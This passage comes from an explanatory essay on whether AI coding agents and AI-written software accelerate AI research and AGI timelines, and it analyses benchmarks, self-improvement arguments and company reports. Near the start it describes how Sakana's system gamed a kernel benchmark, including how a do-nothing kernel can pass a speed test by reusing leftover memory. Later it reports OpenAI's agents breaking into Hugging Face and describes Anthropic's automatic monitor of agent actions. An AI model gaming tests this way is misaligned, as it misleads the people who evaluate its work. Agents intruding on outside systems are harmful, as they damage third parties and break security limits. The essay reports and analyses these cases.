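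Sakana admitted the problem in a correction, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise its paper and results.

A kernel that does nothing can sometimes pass a speed test. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the common tricks in its own benchmark of kernels. The evaluator first runs the original program, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel, which may get the same piece of memory for its output. If the kernel does nothing, the old answer is still there, so the evaluator accepts it and records a very high speed. Clearing the memory between the two runs prevents this, but the evaluator's designer has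 to anticipate the problem.

Hidden tests can catch some tricks that nobody has thought of. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes thousands of attempts by agents to speed up kernels and other programs. The researchers also scored the results on tasks they had held back from the agents. If a program does well only on the tests the agent could use, its speedup probably isn't real. Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that they penalise models that do what the tester intended.

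Sakana's mistake is a good reason to distrust any speedup that nobody has checked outside the search that found it. It is much weaker evidence that code found by search is inefficient, because a false speedup disappears once people use the program for real work. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule kept saving resources after Google installed it. Testers can also check a faster version against the old program, much as Carlini's agents checked their compiler against GCC.

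### Where waste remains

Inefficient code could delay AGI more if it is in a part of the program that takes up much of the running time. Suppose agents rewrite a part of a training program that takes 1% of the running time, and the new version takes ten times as long. The whole run then takes 9% longer. If hardware doubles in computing power every 18 months, better chips make up for that in a little over two months. If the rewritten part had instead taken half of the running time, the run would take 5.5 times as long, and better chips would make up for that in about three years and eight months. But developers have a strong incentive to time code that takes so much of the run and to look for a faster version.

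The inefficiency premise therefore still holds for much ordinary code that nobody times, such as prototypes and internal tools, where the waste usually matters little. It also holds for programs whose speed or correctness is hard to measure, because a search then has no reliable measure to optimize. GSO suggests that agents still leave waste in large programs whose slow parts are hard to find or that need work in low-level languages, though agents are improving quickly. The premise no longer holds for kernels and other heavily used routines that have a good test.

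The charge of inefficiency fits trained weights better than any of these examples. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and performs roughly two operations per weight for every chunk of text it produces, so it needs about 800 billion operations to add 36 and 59. A processor can do this with one instruction. Developers accept the inefficiency because nobody knows how to write a short program that does everything else the model can do. For arithmetic, the model can write a line of code and run that instead.

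## Whether AI-written software speeds up AI research

AI agents already write some of the software that companies use to train new AI models. If the new models are better programmers, they could speed up work on their successors, and even a huge programming job might not take long. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics have argued that this feedback would soon fade.

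### A compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made one such argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which The New Yorker published in March 2021. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang's target was the idea of programs designing better and better versions of themselves without end. One of his examples is a compiler, which can translate its own source code:

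1. A programmer writes the source code of a better compiler, and the old compiler translates it. The result, C1, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler produced it.
2. C1 translates the same source code. The result, C2, produces fast programs and also runs fast.
3. C2 translates the source code once more and produces an exact copy of C2.

The improvement stops there because C1 and C2 follow the same source code, so they translate any program the same way, though C1 takes longer. GCC's developers use this to test their compiler, by having it translate itself repeatedly and checking that the last two results match. To get a better compiler than C2, somebody has to think of a better way to translate programs.

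This is a good argument against the idea that a program can improve without limit just by processing itself. But unlike a compiler, a coding agent can change its own source code. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% using an edit suggested by Gemini models, so a model helped to speed up the training of its successors slightly.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* would count this as recursive self-improvement, a term it uses for any series of AI systems that help to create better ones, even if people still do almost all of the work and the gains quickly fade. The size of the feedback therefore matters more than whether it exists. Suppose the first round of improvements makes research 10% faster, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20%. In Chiang's example, the later rounds add nothing. If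 each round added as much as the one before, the total would keep growing without limit.

### Whether better minds get harder to design

Ramez Naam, a novelist who has taught at Singularity University, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, which is a reason to expect each round to add less. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot exactly simulate systems of more than a few electrons. Even their fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

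Naam supposes that designing intelligence is also a problem of this kind. In his post's example, a human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. If the work needed grows with the square of the intelligence, the team did 2² = 4 units of work. The AI, being twice as intelligent, can do 8 units in the same time, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and the series never gets past 4, double the intelligence of the first AI.

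They depend on the assumptions that every generation has the same resources and that each designer has to start from scratch. The table shows what happens if either assumption is false.

| Generation | Naam's assumptions | Each builds on the last design | Resources double each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 4.41 | 8 |
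| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 5.72 | 16 |

In the middle case, the team needed only 3 units of work to get from intelligence 1 to 2, since 2² − 1² = 3, and each later generation does 3 units of work per unit of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows by a fairly steady amount each generation, without limit. If resources double each generation, intelligence does too, even though every designer starts from scratch and the problem is as hard as Naam supposed.

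In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern criticises Naam for assuming fixed resources. An AI can use more computers, and people can run many copies of it. Gwern also quotes the original version of Naam's post, in which the AI's successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI. This made no sense to Gwern, because an AI could always copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent.

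His broader objection is that a problem's formal difficulty is a poor guide to how well people can do on it in practice. Finding the exact shortest route through a long list of cities is very hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, someone designing a mind may not need the best possible design.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. These are strong arguments against using complexity theory to put a low ceiling on AI, but they don't show that AI would improve quickly. Gwern concludes that setting such a limit would take a much more detailed analysis of how computing power turns into performance.

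Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, offered a less gloomy model than Naam's on its blog. If designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching a level roughly proportional to T log T after time T. Going from T = 100 to T = 200 would then multiply intelligence by 2.3, compared with 2 under steady growth. CITP acknowledges that nobody knows whether designing machines is like this, but says the possibility casts real doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

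Naam's best evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors. Those processors then help to design the next ones. The time the chips take to double in power has stayed roughly constant, so this feedback has neither caused an explosion nor fizzled out after one doubling. Steady doubling is much closer to the last column of the table than to Naam's column, presumably because Intel's computers kept improving and the company kept spending more.

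Chiang and Naam both argued against a runaway process that begins once machines are very intelligent. Much less feedback could still shorten the time to AGI. If AI doubled the speed of research and never sped it up further, work that would have taken forty years would take twenty.

Naam also thought that strong AI was unlikely to come soon because companies had little incentive to build it. He had sentient machines in mind, and asked who would want a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. That reason is much weaker now, because companies have plenty of incentive to build systems that can do research, whether or not they are sentient.

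### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes up 40% of the work in AI research, and agents make it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.56.

Even if coding took no time, the factor could not exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it works the same way as the ceiling in Fred Brooks's argument about better tools. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers started producing much more code and reviewing it became a new bottleneck.

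AI can also help with the other parts of research, but probably not equally. Here is an invented example of how a research project might change.

| Activity | Time before AI | Speedup | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40 days | 10 times | 4 days |
| Running experiments | 30 days | none | 30 days |
| Choosing problems and interpreting results | 20 days | 2 times | 10 days |
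| Review and safety checks | 10 days | 2 times | 5 days |
| Total | 100 days | 2 times | 49 days |

The project now takes about half as long, and experiments take up 61% of the time instead of 30%. Further improvements in coding could save at most another four days.

Researchers can work on other projects while an experiment runs, and then the limit is how many experiments the laboratory's chips can run. If it has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and agents prepare 1,000, then 900 have to wait. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). They were using the company's coding agent, Codex, more, but they also had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from Codex.

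Better software can save some of this computing power. A faster kernel reduces the amount each experiment needs, and better judgement means fewer wasted experiments. If AI helps researchers pick ideas that work one time in five instead of one in ten, they get twice as many successes from the same chips. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of the best improvements help only at large scale, researchers can't simply replace a few large experiments with lots of small ones.

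### What the companies report

The companies with the most advanced models have the best evidence of how much AI helps, but they are reporting on themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. By Amdahl's law, a gain that large would require AI to have sped up at least three quarters of their work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It also says its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

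In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the automation of its research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic rates work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in a task. At level 3, it does large portions of the task under close human direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

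Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

The change in six months is striking, but the share of work at level 4 doesn't determine how much faster people get through all of their work. Suppose 26% of the work is at level 4 and takes a tenth of the human time it used to, 64% is at level 3 and takes half, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. People then need about 45% of the time they used to, so they work about 2.2 times as fast. If level 3 work instead takes five sixths of the time it used to, they work only about 1.5 times as fast, even with the same 26% at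 level 4.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Its agents now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. Agents may save researchers a lot of time, but they also need a lot of chips. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively.

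The amount of effort agents put in doesn't show how much useful work they do, and they still need help. Irtafax's Ukrainian report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* gives OpenAI's figures for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that succeeded. The interventions may have been short. If a person spends half an hour correcting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent still saves five and a half hours. But someone has to notice the problem, and the figure leaves out tasks on which the agent failed.

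OpenAI doesn't claim that its research has sped up in line with these numbers. It says the overall pace probably won't keep up with them because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Help Net Security adds that researchers rarely used the agents for high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge results, and decide whether to release a system.

AI models began improving faster in about 2024, by both Ho and colleagues' measure and METR's. Coding agents like Claude Code can't have started this acceleration, because Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025. But they may be helping to sustain it, since developers have to find harder improvements after making the easiest ones.

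### Agents that do the research

Direct tests of whether agents can do research have given very different results. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model scored 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

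Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. The agents seem to have the same strength as AlphaEvolve, since they had a reliable score to work towards and could try many ideas.

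Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the original authors judge the results. The agents managed all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results, so programming was not what stopped the agents. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, however, and human researchers also have work rejected.

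Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement separately. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

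Choosing moments when the researcher went wrong favors the models. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If a researcher made good and bad choices equally often, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 42% of the time. It could still be useful as an adviser if the researcher could tell which of its ideas were better than their own.

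Anthropic also argues that good judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at much of this. This is a reasonable account of recent AI research, but the argument is weaker if AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer. Anthropic admits that today's training methods may not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

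### Supervision and safety

A company can remove some bottlenecks by taking people out of the process, but then it needs another way to check what its AI agents do. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they happen, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to Mint, another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about fifty of them.

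These checks also use computing power. Irtafax reports that monitoring at OpenAI can use about 20% as much as the work it checks. If agents did ten times as much work, monitoring would presumably need about ten times as much computing power, though companies may find more efficient ways to do it.

Safety problems can also interrupt research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its security. A shortage of programmers didn't cause that delay, and faster coding might have made it more likely by producing more capable agents before the security was ready. Anthropic says its own measurements would change if companies agreed to slow down together.

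### When the feedback would sustain itself

Agents that speed up research today will not necessarily make it faster every year. As developers use up the easier improvements, the next ones may take more work, much as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake predicts. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI training takes d times as much research as the one before, and the better models it produces make research s times as fast. Then

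time for the next doubling = (d/s) × time for the last.

If s is larger than d, progress speeds up. If it is smaller, progress slows down, even though AI is helping more and more.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies, and d is 1.5. If s is 1.2, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, so the fifth takes 11 months and the tenth takes almost three years. If s is 1.8, each doubling takes a sixth less time than the one before, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 27 months. That is impossible, so something else, most likely the supply of chips, would have to become the limit.

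Small differences in s therefore lead to very different futures, and the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish between them. Anthropic's staff may know roughly how much faster they work with AI, but s depends on how much that speedup grows with each new generation of models. We also can't work out d from a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, because companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time.

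Slowing progress would not necessarily put AGI decades away. If s is 1.2, the first five doublings take only about three years and make training 32 times as efficient. Whether that would be enough depends on how far today's methods are from AGI.

### What today's long forecasts rest on

Some experts still expect AGI to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

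Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had. Half of that 80% implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, an AI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. An AI that outperformed nearly every programmer and scientist would not qualify if it were still worse than the best judges or teachers.

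The panel's dates summarise many people's opinions, so they don't depend on any one argument. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts much more weight on software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every 4.25 months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours by about May 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours by about September 2028. The group treats automating coding as a step towards AGI, so it expects AI to overcome the critics' main obstacle early. It then asks how much automated coding would speed up the rest of the research.

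An AI that has a 50% chance of completing a clearly specified task that would take a person a working year still falls far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that they lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well, and that researchers should build systems that learn how the world works from more than text. If he is right, people need new learning methods, and writing more code for the existing ones won't help. Coding agents would also be of limited help, because they can quickly test a new method but might not think of one themselves.

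The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, mostly because of limits on computing power. He argues that AI companies have recently made rapid gains by using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, and that continuing this will become very expensive. His argument is more about hardware than software, and his forecast of slower progress doesn't give a date for AGI.

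Andrej Karpathy comes closest to the original argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AGI was about a decade away. Most of his reasons concern what models lack, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after training. But he also said coding agents had been little help with nanochat, because it was so unlike the code they had learned from. He thought this was a reason to doubt that they would soon automate AI research, which depends on writing code that nobody has written before. He said this before agents wrote a C compiler and translated Bun into Rust, though both of those jobs had existing programs to follow.
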